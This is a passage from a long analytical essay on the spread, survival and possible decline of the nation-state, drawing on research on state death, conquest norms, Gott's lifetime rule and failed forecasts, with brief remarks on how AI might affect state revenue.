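Wimmer and Feinstein conclude that nationalists succeeded when the balance of power shifted in their favour. Over time, nationalists could recruit more followers and discredit the existing regime. Wars also helped them by weakening that regime, even when the fighting was elsewhere and had nothing to do with nationalism. For example, fighting in Algeria and Cameroon made France less willing to hold on to its West African colonies, which became independent in 1960. New nation-states nearby gave nationalists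 a model and allies. These results held when Wimmer and Feinstein compared each territory only with itself in other years, which removes the influence of permanent differences between territories.

After 1914, the spread of nation-states seems to have depended less on war and more on imitation. Before 1915, each war elsewhere in an empire raised the odds that a territory would become a nation-state by about 68%. After 1914 the figure was only 27%, and the effect of wars in the territory itself was no longer statistically significant. The effect of new nation-states next door was at least as large in the later period. However, when Wimmer and Feinstein tested whether any effect changed steadily over time, only the effect of an empire's strength clearly did. Strong empires were better at preventing nation-states from forming until the 1970s. But an empire's rulers can lack the will to use the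 means they have to preserve it. The Soviet Union broke up while Moscow still commanded a very large share of the world's military and economic power, and Britain and France had earlier planned much of their departure from Africa.

### What industry, literacy and direct rule did not explain

Wimmer and Feinstein found no evidence for the best-known theories of modernisation. Industrialisation, which Gellner thought decisive, made no significant difference. Latin American countries became nation-states before they had industry, and many African countries did so when they had little, while the industrial republics of the Soviet Union did so only in 1991. Literacy, central to Anderson's account, did not help explain the rise of nation-states either. Communist governments and colonial empires taught many people to read long before those people had nation-states. Tilly and others had argued that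 nationalism grew as governments replaced local notables with their own officials, because people noticed and resented foreign rule more. Wimmer and Feinstein found that territories under more direct rule were, if anything, less likely to become nation-states, but this result came mostly from a few rich Middle Eastern monarchies.

These findings are weaker evidence against the theories than they first appear. Nobody has figures on how flexible the workforce was in Burma in 1880, so Wimmer and Feinstein measured industrialisation by the length of railway track per square kilometre. They measured direct rule by government spending per head, and interpolated between estimates of literacy to fill the gaps. Poor measurements can hide a real effect, though Wimmer and Feinstein got similar results with other measures of industry where they had them. They also say that they tested whether conditions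 and outcomes went together, not whether the mechanisms in each theory were at work.

The study also has two limits that better data of the same kind would not fix. Because they started in 1816, they studied how the nation-state spread, not how Britain, France and the United States invented it. Industry or print could have mattered greatly to its invention but little to its spread, just as a country can adopt the railway without having invented the steam engine. And because they used the borders of 2001, their data don't include Kurdistan or Tibet as separate cases, so they are little help in explaining why some nationalists failed.

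### Whether states copied a world model

The sociologist John Meyer attributes the spread of nation-states to a worldwide culture. In a 1997 article, he and his colleagues imagined explorers discovering an unknown society on an island. They predicted that it would soon have a government with the usual ministries, official statistics about its economy and a seat at the United Nations, regardless of what the islanders needed. On this view, leaders adopt the nation-state because influential people everywhere treat it as the proper way to organise a country. That would explain why very different countries have similar constitutions, school systems and ministries, even when some are too poor to run them.

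Wimmer and Feinstein's results did not support the idea that nation-states spread because societies adopted a worldwide model. Territories whose rulers belonged to more international organisations were no more likely to become nation-states, and the growing number of nation-states in the world didn't predict when another territory would become one. They argue that the form spread from neighbour to neighbour, and that the worldwide model may be a result of this spread rather than its cause.

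Their test has trouble detecting a worldwide influence, however. A model that influenced every territory at once would raise the odds everywhere, and the odds did rise sharply after 1945, but the statistical method treats such a rise as an effect of time without identifying its cause. Wimmer and Feinstein suggest American support for self-determination, economic growth that made small countries viable, and the declining popularity of colonies in Britain and France, any of which is as plausible as the influence of the United Nations. In 2016 Xue Li and Alexander Hicks reanalysed the data and argued that the world model did matter, but Wimmer and Feinstein replied that the evidence was still not robust. Contagion seems the better explanation for the nineteenth century, when there was hardly a world model to copy. Meyer's theory is more convincing for the decades after 1945, especially in explaining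 why new governments keep the nation-state form once they have it.

Leaders also had a practical reason to copy the nation-state. Wimmer argues in *Waves of War* that the first nation-states gave their people public services and a say in politics in return for taxes and military service, which made these states more powerful than empires and dynasties. In 1793 revolutionary France ordered a mass conscription, and its armies soon outnumbered those of any single enemy. Prussia's king lost half his territory after Napoleon defeated him in 1806, and his ministers responded by freeing the serfs and introducing general military service. Turkish and Japanese nationalists later took Germany as their model, and Arab and Kurdish nationalists followed Turkey.

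### War as a result of the change

War also followed from the spread of the nation-state. Wimmer and Min listed 484 wars between 1816 and 2001, each with more than 1,000 battle deaths, and recorded them by where they were fought. Many earlier datasets had assigned colonial wars to the ruling empire. More than twice as many territories were at war around the time they became nation-states as several decades earlier or later. Wars of secession peaked just before the change, while interstate wars and other civil wars rose just after it. In a statistical model that controlled for income, population, oil and other causes, the risk of civil war was 25% above average during the fifty years beginning in the decade before the change.

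A new rule about who may govern gives people new reasons to fight. An emperor could rule many peoples without undermining his claim to power. A government that acts for one nation is tempted to favour its own people, which gives minorities a reason to rebel and neighbouring states a reason to protect their kin across the border. In line with this, Wimmer and Min found that civil war since 1950 was more likely where governments discriminated more against ethnic minorities. Latin America is an exception, since its later civil wars were mostly revolutionary. The same reasoning suggests that replacing the nation with a new principle of rule would be dangerous during the transition, even if the eventual result were peaceful.

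### Conditions that could favour another form

If nation-states spread because of war, mass armies and imitation, their success shows how well they did under those conditions, which may not last. Wars of conquest have become much rarer since 1945. Armies that depend more on machines, including AI weapons, need fewer citizens, which gives governments less reason to provide what they offered in return for military service. Leaders in 1900 copied nation-states because the most powerful countries were nation-states. Future leaders might copy a company, a federation or an empire if it were visibly richer and stronger.

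This has not happened automatically. Many new governments of the 1950s and 1960s admired the Soviet Union and copied its party organisation and five-year plans, but they ruled in the name of their own nations. A rival form also has to exist before anyone can choose it. France, the Hanseatic League and Florence were all working organisations when merchants and towns chose between them. Spruyt's argument also suggests that states prefer to deal with other states, so a newcomer that could not get recognition, sign treaties or join international organisations would be at a disadvantage even if it governed better.

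Like nationalism, the nation-state may outlive the conditions that spread it. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and both remained nation-states. Conquest became rarer while the number of nation-states grew. Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, but other states still treated the country as a state, and it kept its seat at the United Nations. Schools, passports, elections and international law are all now organised around nation-states, and these may be enough to sustain the nation-state without mass armies.

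Nation-states may be strong, but surviving quiet times is weak evidence of it. Spain had ruled most of its American empire for nearly three centuries when Napoleon invaded Spain in 1808, and by 1825 it had lost everything on the American mainland. The colonists had read about the revolutions in France and the United States decades earlier, and a few had already plotted or rebelled without success. A change in the conditions that favour nation-states might likewise have little visible effect for generations, until a war or financial collapse came when another form of political organisation was available.

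## How long states and political forms have lasted

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2008) points out in *State Death* that about half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. Researchers can use such losses to estimate a state's risk of ending in a given year, and historians have dated enough ancient states and empires to extend the estimates back thousands of years. It is much harder to estimate how long the nation-state will last as a form of political organisation, because it has spread around the world only once and has not yet ended.

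### How many states have died

Fazal says that a state dies when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, even if its borders stay the same. She therefore counts the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, reports that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when there were only about a third as many states as now. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period. The journalist Linda Kinstler (2026), in *איך מדינות מתות* ("How States Die"), cites the total from Fazal's book, in which 66 of 207 states, or nearly a third, had died by 2000, most of them violently.

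Fazal (2004), *State Death in the International System*, looked for the causes of state death using event history analysis, the method that Wimmer and Feinstein used to study the rise of nation-states. She found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Each rival fears that the other will seize the land between them, and neither can credibly promise to stay out. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland between 1772 and 1795, and Japan annexed Korea in 1910 after wars with China and Russia. Fazal also found that a state's own power made surprisingly little difference to its survival.

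Formal recognition seems to have helped states survive. African and Asian countries that had only commercial treaties with Britain or France were less likely to survive than countries in Latin America and the Middle East that hosted British or French embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and it later annexed all three.

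Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011*, count many more states, with 134 in 1816 and 363 over the whole period. The number of states fell steeply in the mid-nineteenth century as states merged with or conquered one another, reached its lowest point in 1912, and has grown since 1945.

These lists differ because their compilers disagreed about what a state is. Most earlier researchers used the list of the Correlates of War project, which collects data on the causes of war. To appear on it before 1920, a country needed at least 500,000 people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France, and only 23 countries qualified in 1816. In *State Membership in the International System*, Fazal kept the population rule but also accepted countries that had signed treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France. Griffiths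 and Butcher dropped the requirement for ties with Europe and asked for a population of 100,000, self-government, and sovereignty that nobody contested or that the relevant powers acknowledged. Butcher and Griffiths (2020), *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2*, lowered the population requirement to 10,000, and the total rose to 482.

The death rate depends heavily on which list of states is used. Butcher and Griffiths added 120 entries in 2020, all of which had ended by 1944. Since fewer than 200 states existed in 2016, more than 280 of their 482 entries had ended by then, or nearly three in five, compared with a third of Fazal's. Some of these deaths were hardly noticeable at the time. In their list, nine small German states end on 18 August 1866, when they signed an alliance with Prussia that led to a federation, although eight remained monarchies until 1918 and the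 ninth, Lübeck, remained a self-governing city. Some places also appear more than once, such as the Balinese kingdom of Gianyar, which has three entries because it lost and regained its independence twice before 1900.

### Why conquest became rare

On Fazal's list, violent state death almost stopped after 1945. She attributes this mainly to a norm against taking territory by force. The United Nations Charter forbade this, and new states made similar commitments in the founding documents of the Arab League and the Organization of African Unity. The United States had finished its own expansion and wanted stability, so it did much to enforce the norm.

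Fazal points out that governments that invaded other countries usually did not annex them. The Soviet Union in Hungary in 1956 and Vietnam in Cambodia in 1978 installed friendly governments but claimed almost no land. The main exceptions were North Vietnam, which took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq, which seized Kuwait in 1990 and held it until a US-led coalition drove it out. Because of this norm, rulers no longer feared conquest and had less reason to govern well. Fazal cites Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, who did not need a strong army to defend his borders and could concentrate on enriching himself.

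Using more comprehensive data on attempts to seize territory, Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, confirmed that attempts to conquer whole states had become rare, but found that attempts to take parts of states were far more common than earlier researchers had recognised. Before 1945, governments often started a war and then occupied large territories. More recently they have tended to seize a small area, preferably one with few people and no garrison, and then try to avoid a war over it.

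Altman reasons that a norm against taking territory should have reduced these small seizures too, but they have not declined. He concludes that large conquests became rare because governments have been avoiding war. His book *Taking Territory* (2026) develops the argument, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

Fazal can reply that the norm was meant to prevent wars, since disputes over land had caused so many of them. The causes are hard to separate statistically because nuclear weapons, the United Nations and American dominance all arrived at about the same time. Altman and Fazal agree about what happened to whole states, but disagree about what would make conquest common again. On Fazal's view, it could return if the United States stopped defending the norm, whereas on Altman's, the expected cost of war would have to fall.

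Douglas Lemke raises a different objection to Fazal's explanation. His book *How States Die* (2025) also studies groups that control territory without recognition. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch's note on the book gives Somaliland and rebels who can keep a government out of an area as examples. Lemke's chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), which covers only the developing world, finds that death became less likely after 1945 for these unrecognised groups but not for recognised states. Fazal's explanation predicts the reverse, since the norm is supposed to protect recognised states. However, Lemke also defines state death more broadly. He says that Somalia died in 1991, when its government collapsed without foreign conquest, which a norm against conquest could not have prevented.

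Conquest may also have become rare before 1945, at least in some places. *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) shows that European states took no territory from each other's established colonies between 1815 and 1914, while violently subjugating the people who lived in them. These states considered one another civilised, and thought that only civilised nations had rights under international law. Goettlich therefore expects governments to change whom the rule against conquest protects rather than abandon it.

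### Conquest since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the first attempt in more than thirty years to conquer an internationally recognised country outright. Russia has declared Crimea and four other Ukrainian regions annexed, and in 2025 it held about a fifth of the country. Ukraine has nevertheless kept its own government and foreign policy, so it has not died by Fazal's definition. She warned in 2022 that a limited conquest accepted by other governments might do more harm in the long run than a larger one they rejected. In *Conquests Are Back* (2025), she argued that the norm against conquest was crumbling.

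The United States, which Fazal had called the norm's main defender, has also challenged it. In 2019 it accepted Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order* lists President Trump's threats against Canada, and against Denmark over Greenland, among the current dangers. Azerbaijan recaptured Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, and the Armenian republic that had governed it for three decades dissolved. Other governments had regarded the territory as Azerbaijan's, so the republic's end does not count as a state death in lists of recognised states.

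Most borders are not in dispute. Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, estimates that 80% of neighbouring pairs of states either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. Only 24 pairs, about 7%, have an active dispute that has involved military force or threats in the past two decades. New disputes become very rare once two neighbours have had twenty years without one.

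Schultz also points out that conquests before 1945 clustered around the two world wars, so the risks to different states are linked. If Russia's war remains isolated, a few states near Russia and China face most of the danger. A larger war could reopen many borders at once. Even then, today's conquerors want to enlarge their own states. The international lawyer Monica Hakimi says in Columbia Law School's *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law* that nobody currently has a plausible proposal for replacing territorial states as the main political units.

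### Whether states grow weaker with age

Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) examines how long 41 ancient empires lasted. Their lifetimes fitted an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years. In such a distribution, the risk of ending is the same at every age, so an empire that has lasted three centuries is as likely to survive the next decade as one founded last year. A mean of 220 years implies a risk of about 0.45% a year, or 37% over a century.

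Marten Scheffer and colleagues reached a different result in *The vulnerability of aging states* (PNAS, 2023). They analysed hundreds of pre-modern states, including 324 from the Mortality of States index, a Cambridge database that begins with the first dynasty of Egypt. A state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. The researchers suggested that environmental damage, growing complexity, rising inequality and elites who take more and more for themselves could all weaken a state.

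Scheffer and colleagues had far more cases than the 41 empires, which are too few to rule out a moderate effect of age. But states that lasted only a few years left fewer records, and if historians have missed many of them, young states look safer than they were. The dates also depend on judgement. If a change of dynasty counts as the end of a state, China is a series of states that mostly lasted less than three centuries, rather than one very old state.

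In Fazal's record for 1816 to 1945, one of about 65 states died every three years, so each state had roughly a 0.5% risk of dying each year. This is close to Arbesman's figure for ancient empires. If that risk had continued after 1945, when the world had about 145 states on average, around 60 would have died by now. Only about a dozen have, depending on how one counts mergers and occupations, so the risk has fallen by roughly four fifths.

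This fall may not be permanent. Most of today's states became independent after 1945, so if the pattern Scheffer and colleagues found still holds, these states' risk of ending should keep rising for another century or so.

### A forecast from age alone

Nobody has a list of political forms comparable to these lists of states. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to forecast without one in *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects* (1993). If you come across something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that you are not in the first or last 2.5% of its lifetime. When 2.5% has passed, the remaining lifetime is 39 times as long as the past, and when 97.5% has passed, it is 1/39 as long. So, with 95% confidence, its remaining lifetime will be between 1/39 and 39 times its past. The same reasoning gives a 50% range of one third to three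 times its past.

If the nation-state began with the French Revolution in 1789, it is 237 years old in 2026. The table gives its age from that date and from three other possible starting dates, each of which suits a different question.

| What might end | Approximate start | 50% range, further years | 95% range, further years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nation-state | 1789 | 79 to 711 | 6 to 9,200 |
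| The nation-state as the worldwide norm | 1945 | 27 to 243 | 2 to 3,200 |
| The territorial state in Europe | 1300 | 242 to 2,180 | 19 to 28,000 |
| States of any kind | 3100 BC | 1,700 to 15,400 | 130 to 200,000 |

According to the first row, the nation-state could end in 2032 or still exist after the year 11,000. The rule also gives a chance of *a*/(*a* + *t*) that something of age *a* will last at least another *t* years. For the nation-state, the chance of lasting at least another century is 70%, another thousand years 19%, and another ten thousand 2%.

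Gott had applied the idea to the Berlin Wall when he saw it in 1969. The Wall was eight years old, so he gave it a 50% chance of lasting between about three and twenty-four more years. It fell twenty years later, but this one success is weak evidence for the method, because its 50% predictions should be wrong about half the time.

The physicist Carlton Caves used dogs to show the main weakness of Gott's rule. He listed 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department, picked the six that were over ten years old, and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. The rule gives each dog an even chance of reaching that age, but Gott declined the bets. The rule works only for someone who knows so little about how long such things usually last that a lifetime of one to ten years seems as likely as one of a thousand to ten thousand. We know less about political forms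 than about dogs, but we do know some of what sustained the nation-state, such as schools, conscription and international recognition, and the rule uses none of this knowledge.

The assumption that we are observing the nation-state at a random moment in its history is also doubtful. Gott warned against using the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, since the guests are there because it has just begun. Similarly, people may be asking about the nation-state now because they see signs that something is about to change.

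The rule also makes a strong assumption about risk. It implies that the yearly chance of ending is 1 divided by the thing's age, or about 0.42% for the nation-state today, which is almost the same as the risk Arbesman found for empires. But under the rule, the risk falls as the nation-state ages, whereas Arbesman found a constant risk and Scheffer and colleagues found a rising one. The nation-state has a 19% chance of lasting another thousand years if Gott's rule is right, and about a 1% chance if its risk stays constant at the level Arbesman found. We cannot tell from age alone which of these patterns political forms follow.

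### What the death of a state says about the form

Figures on how long individual states have lasted don't settle how long the nation-state will last as a political form, because a state can die while the form survives, as happened when the Soviet Union ended. The same is true of companies, to which Arbesman compared empires. Most companies disappear within a few decades, but the company survives as a legal form. Most of the states that have died since 1945 either merged with another nation-state, as East Germany did, or split into several, as Czechoslovakia did. Many of those that died in the nineteenth century, such as the emirates and sultanates on Butcher and Griffiths's list, were not nation-states, so their deaths are even weaker evidence of how well nation-states last.

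The low death rate of states since 1945 is only weak evidence that the nation-state will last. The same conditions protected all of the nearly 200 states, including American power, open trade and the fear of nuclear war, so their survival over those decades is closer to one long test than to thousands of separate ones. When such conditions change, many states can change at once. In 1914 the only sizeable republics in Europe were France, Switzerland and Portugal. The Russian, Austrian, German and Ottoman dynasties all lost power between 1917 and 1922, and most of the countries that replaced their empires became republics.

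The states that came back are better evidence for the nation-state. According to Fazal, about half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later regained their independence, and nationalist resistance to the conqueror was an important predictor of their return. Where people resisted in this way, they still wanted a state of their own after losing one. But a returning state can have a different form. Korea was a hereditary monarchy when it lost its independence in 1910. When Koreans regained it after the Second World War, neither new government restored the dynasty, and both claimed to rule in the name of the Korean people.

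## Earlier predictions that the nation-state would end

People have predicted the end of the nation-state for almost as long as it has existed. In Foreign Affairs (1997), the management writer Peter Drucker traced the idea to Immanuel Kant and the early Industrial Revolution, when writers began to argue that economic ties would prove stronger than nationalist passions. Kant is a doubtful example, since in 1795 he wanted a federation of free states and feared that a world monarchy would become a despotism. But many later forecasters did make this economic argument.

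### Eight forecasts

In *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and Engels wrote that national differences were "daily more and more vanishing" because of free trade, the world market and the similar living conditions that industry created everywhere. They expected workers' rule to speed this up, but thought workers would first have to win power nation by nation.

The British historian E. H. Carr expected war and economic planning to undermine the nation-state, though trade had not. Carr (1945) argued in *Nationalism and After* that small states could no longer defend themselves or run a modern economy alone, and he doubted that the world would again contain more than sixty states that were sovereign in the old sense. He favoured large multinational units and, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*, cited the Soviet Union as a workable combination of central authority and respect for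 national aspirations.

By the 1960s, people who predicted the end of the nation-state usually expected multinational companies to cause it. The economist Charles Kindleberger wrote in 1969 that the nation-state was "just about through as an economic unit", because supertankers, containers and cheap air travel had made economic independence impossible. In *The Internationalization of Capital and the Nation State*, Murray (1971) quoted him and asked who would do for companies abroad what their own governments did for them at home.

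Most of the other forecasts date from the 1990s. Hobsbawm ended *Nations and Nationalism since 1780* by suggesting that nationalism was past its peak, as the world economy and international bodies took over much of what nations had done. He saw historians' growing understanding of nationalism as a welcome sign of its decline, since Hegel had said that wisdom comes at dusk. The French diplomat Jean-Marie Guéhenno argued in 1993 that networks of companies and people were making territory, and therefore politics based on territory, less important. The management consultant Kenichi Ohmae (1996) argued in *The End of the Nation State*, first published in 1995, that governments had lost control of their exchange rates and now mostly redistributed wealth that regional economies created.

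The military historian Martin van Creveld argued in *The Rise and Decline of the State* (1999) that nuclear weapons had made major war too dangerous, so states had lost the purpose they were built for. He thought that since the 1970s states had also been running out of money for the welfare payments that kept citizens loyal. In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected computers to destroy the state's ability to tax.

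| Forecast | Expected cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Marx and Engels, 1848 | World trade, then workers' rule | Italy and Germany became nation-states by 1871. In 1914 most of Europe's large socialist parties backed their own governments in the war. |
| Carr, 1945 | Modern war and economic planning | The United Nations grew from 51 members to 193, and the Soviet Union broke up into national states. |
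| Kindleberger, 1969 | Cheap transport and multinational companies | Multinationals grew enormously, but during the 1970s many governments nationalised foreign oil companies. |
| Hobsbawm, 1990 | A world economy and international bodies | The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia split along national lines within three years. |
| Guéhenno, 1993 | Networks that ignore territory | Companies did organise across borders, but where they operate still largely decides which laws bind them. |
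| Ohmae, 1995 | Mobile capital and regional economies | Regions such as Hong Kong and its neighbours in southern China prospered, and China's central government tightened its control over them. |
| Davidson and Rees-Mogg, 1997 | Untaxable digital money and mobile earners | Tax revenue rose as a share of the economy. |
| Van Creveld, 1999 | Nuclear peace and unaffordable welfare | The great powers have not fought each other directly, but their governments still run large armies and welfare systems. |

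Some writers in the 1990s made milder claims that proved more accurate. The banker Walter Wriston argued in *The Twilight of Sovereignty* (1992) that information technology was eroding the state's power to act alone, but that nation-states would not disappear and more would form. *Power Shift* (1997), published in *Foreign Affairs*, argued that governments were sharing power with businesses, international organisations and citizens' groups. Both descriptions are broadly accurate today.

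### The Sovereign Individual

Of the eight forecasts, the one by Davidson, an American investment writer, and Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times*, is the easiest to test because they gave numbers and dates. In a hostile review, *Sovereign Nonsense*, Weyl (2022) called it exceptionally influential in the technology world, where it has also inspired plans for online communities that would become states.

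Davidson and Rees-Mogg argued that gunpowder had favoured governments that could organise force on a large scale, but that the microprocessor would favour individuals, because a gunman can't seize ideas and encrypted transactions as he can seize a field or a factory. Anyone with a portable computer and a satellite link could earn a high income without living in a high-tax country, and tax collectors would find it nearly impossible to track online payments. Private digital money would also stop governments from raising revenue by inflation. Governments' capacity to tax would fall by 50–70%. They would resist, at first by restricting technology and eventually by holding rich people to ransom, but this would work "only temporarily, if at all". Power would pass to small jurisdictions that competed for residents as businesses compete for customers. By 2025 an online economy without taxes or government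 would have many millions of participants, and Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected it to be the largest economy in the world.

The OECD, whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, publishes figures relevant to this forecast. Its *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) gives the following averages as percentages of GDP.

| Tax | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All taxes | 30.8 | 32.9 | 31.5 | 33.7 |
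| Personal income | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| Corporate income | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Social security contributions | 7.1 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Value added tax | 5.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.8 |

The provisional average for 2024 was 34.1%, the highest on record. In the European Union, taxes and social contributions rose again, from 40.2% of GDP in 2024 to 40.7% in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in Finance.cz's *Nejvyšší daně v EU platí Francouzi, jak jsou na tom Češi?* ("The French pay the highest taxes in the EU. How do Czechs fare?").

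Twenty-seven of the 38 OECD members took a larger share of GDP in tax in the latest year than in 2000. Ireland had the largest fall, from 30.8% to 21.7%. This is far from the forecast, and the OECD attributes most of the fall since 2010 to an exceptional jump in Irish GDP in 2015, when multinational companies moved assets there on paper. Mobile capital did move to a low-tax location, as Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected, but that location was an ordinary nation-state. Ireland now raises over a fifth of its tax revenue from companies, almost twice the OECD average.

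The forecast about smaller jurisdictions also did badly. The United Nations has grown from 185 members in 1997 to 193 now, but five of the eight new members were existing countries that joined late. Only Timor-Leste, Montenegro and South Sudan became independent in that period, or four countries if Kosovo is counted, which about half of the members recognise.

Davidson and Rees-Mogg correctly predicted that governments would fight back, but they wrongly expected this to fail. More than 100 governments now exchange information on foreign bank accounts every year, and dozens are due to start exchanging information on crypto-assets in 2027. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated in 2023 that the exchange of bank information had cut offshore tax evasion to about a third of its level a decade earlier. Since 2015 EU countries have taxed digital services where the customer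 lives, and in 2018 the US Supreme Court let states make out-of-state online sellers collect sales tax. Governments have also digitised their borders. In October 2025 the EU began recording the faces and fingerprints of most visitors from outside the bloc.

Private digital money did appear, and Bitcoin has at times been worth more than a trillion dollars. But Bitcoin keeps a public record of every payment, which helped American investigators in 2022 to seize coins worth $3.6 billion that a hacker had stolen six years earlier. The private coins people use most for payments are tied to the dollar, and a 2025 American law requires their issuers to back them with dollars or short-term US government debt, so these coins help the United States to borrow.

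Other parts of the book have held up better. OECD countries cut their average corporate tax rate from about 32% in 2000 to about 24%, partly because they were competing for investment. They maintained revenue by abolishing exemptions and relying on growing profits. Many governments also promise more spending than their revenue can cover. US federal debt held by the public has risen from about 45% of GDP in 1997 to about 100%. A future debt crisis could still force states to shrink, but it would have a different cause from the one in the book.

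### Replies at the time

In 1966 the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann challenged the view that the nation-state was finished, in an essay asking whether it was obstinate or obsolete. He was answering colleagues who expected European cooperation over coal and steel to spread to one subject after another, until people's loyalty moved to Europe. Hoffmann thought that governments would cooperate on economic matters, where all of them could gain, but not on defence and diplomacy, where each feared depending on the others. President de Gaulle had just resisted European integration by keeping his ministers away from European meetings for half a year. Armies are still national, as Hoffmann expected, though the euro would probably have surprised him.

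The historian Alan Milward went further in *The European Rescue of the Nation-State* (1992), arguing that governments gave up some authority in order to keep the rest. Most states on the European continent had failed their people in the 1940s through defeat or occupation. Their post-war governments won back loyalty with jobs, farm incomes and welfare, and joined European schemes to pay for promises they could not keep alone. For example, Belgium could not quickly close its expensive coal mines without ruining mining towns, so the European Coal and Steel Community made German producers help to subsidise them.

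In a 1997 article, the sociologist Michael Mann examined four supposed threats to the nation-state: global capitalism, environmental damage, new kinds of identity politics and the decline of major war. He found that they weakened some states and strengthened others, and that European writers often generalised from their own unusual continent. The sociologist Peter Evans similarly argued that businesses still need states. In *What Future for the State in a Global Political Economy?*, he wrote that growing trade and investment had almost certainly not made the nation-state an anachronism, though he thought it foolish to assume that nothing had changed. A few years later the journalist Martin Wolf pointed out that the economy would never be fully globalised, because that would require transport to cost nothing and national laws to make no difference.

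### What the forecasters got right

The forecasters were often right about the economy. Governments lowered tariffs, and the average US tariff on imports fell from nearly 20% in the early 1930s to about 2.5% at the start of 2025. But President Trump then raised it to around 10% within months, mostly by his own orders, which shows how quickly a government can resume using a power it has not given up.

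Ohmae was right that governments had lost much of their control over exchange rates. In September 1992 currency traders forced Britain to abandon its fixed rate against other European currencies, even though the Bank of England spent billions of pounds defending it. EU members have also given up powers that Kindleberger would have expected a state to keep. The European Central Bank sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, and EU law overrides national law in the areas it covers.

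Whether this is a decline depends on the starting point. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Nation-State* notes that railways and long-range nuclear bombers also threatened national sovereignty, and that borders were more porous in the nineteenth century than in the 1990s. Before 1914, people could cross most of Europe without a passport. The forecasters often compared their own time with the 1950s and 1960s, when many governments controlled capital and trade more tightly than they had before 1914.

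Drucker claimed that the nation-state had won every collision between political passion and economic rationality in 200 years. His examples included Mikhail Gorbachev and the liberals of Austria-Hungary, who all thought their economies were too integrated to split. These cases show that nationalism can break up an existing state, so they do not show that existing states are safe. The claim is also too broad. In July 2015 Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms by 61% to 39%, but eight days later their government accepted similar ones to avoid leaving the euro.

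### What the failures imply for AI

The forecasters usually identified a real change that weakened one function of the state, but assumed that governments would do little about it. Instead, governments exchanged bank records when money moved abroad, and let exchange rates float or created a shared currency when traders could break fixed rates. So anyone who predicts that AI will make some function of the state impossible should also explain why governments could not find another way to perform it, perhaps using AI themselves.

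The eight failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem because they were not independent. Most relied on the same mechanism, the cheaper movement of goods, money and information, so their failure is mainly evidence about that mechanism. A run of failed predictions can also precede one that comes true. For most of the nineteenth century, European diplomats expected the Ottoman Empire to collapse, and it did, but not until 1922.

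A more specific reply is that none of these changes replaced human labour or judgement. Trade, containers and the internet changed where people worked and whom they dealt with, but governments could still tax workers and hire officials and soldiers. In 2023 personal income taxes, social security contributions and payroll taxes brought in 17.5% of GDP in the average OECD country, just over half of all tax revenue. Most of that money came from wages, which employers report and most people earn in the country where they were born. Davidson and Rees-Mogg were wrong largely because so few workers moved abroad. The United Nations estimates that only 3.7% of the world's population lived outside their country of birth in 2024, compared with 2.9% in 1990.

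AI that could do most jobs would threaten this source of revenue even if nobody moved. It could also do the work of the tax inspectors and programmers who helped governments adapt before, which might make governments more capable and less dependent on their people. The past forecasts are therefore a good guide to AI that mainly makes communication and trade cheaper, but not to AI that replaces workers.

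## What determines the size and number of states

Carr thought that modern war and industry would leave the world with a few dozen large states, while Davidson and Rees-Mogg thought that computers would break it into many small ones. All three were guessing how new technology changes the size at which a state works best. Economists mostly took borders for granted until the 1990s, when the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia broke up. Since then, they have usually started from the model in Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore's *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997).

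### The costs of being large and of being small

Some government costs hardly depend on population. A country of one million people and a country of a hundred million both need a legal code, a central bank and a foreign ministry, but the larger country can spread the cost over far more taxpayers. Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, reports that smaller countries tend to have larger governments relative to their economies. On cost alone, a single world government would be the cheapest arrangement.

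But while people in a state can choose their own food, they all have to live under the same foreign policy and the same highest court. As a state grows, it takes in more people who would have decided these shared matters differently.

Small countries can be more divided than large ones. Bosnia has about three million people and is far more divided than Japan. People who disagree a great deal may already have formed small states. Spolaore compares states to houses before central heating. People in cold places built small houses, which might still be colder than the big houses in warm places.

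### States on a line

Alesina and Spolaore imagine everyone in the world spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. A person's position represents both where they live and what they want from a government, so neighbours want similar things. Each state is a stretch of the line with a government at one point. A person at distance *d* from their government gets a benefit of *g*(1 − *ad*) from it, where *g* is the value of a government that suits them perfectly and *a* measures how quickly that value falls with distance. Every government costs *k*, whatever the size of the state, and its citizens share the cost equally.

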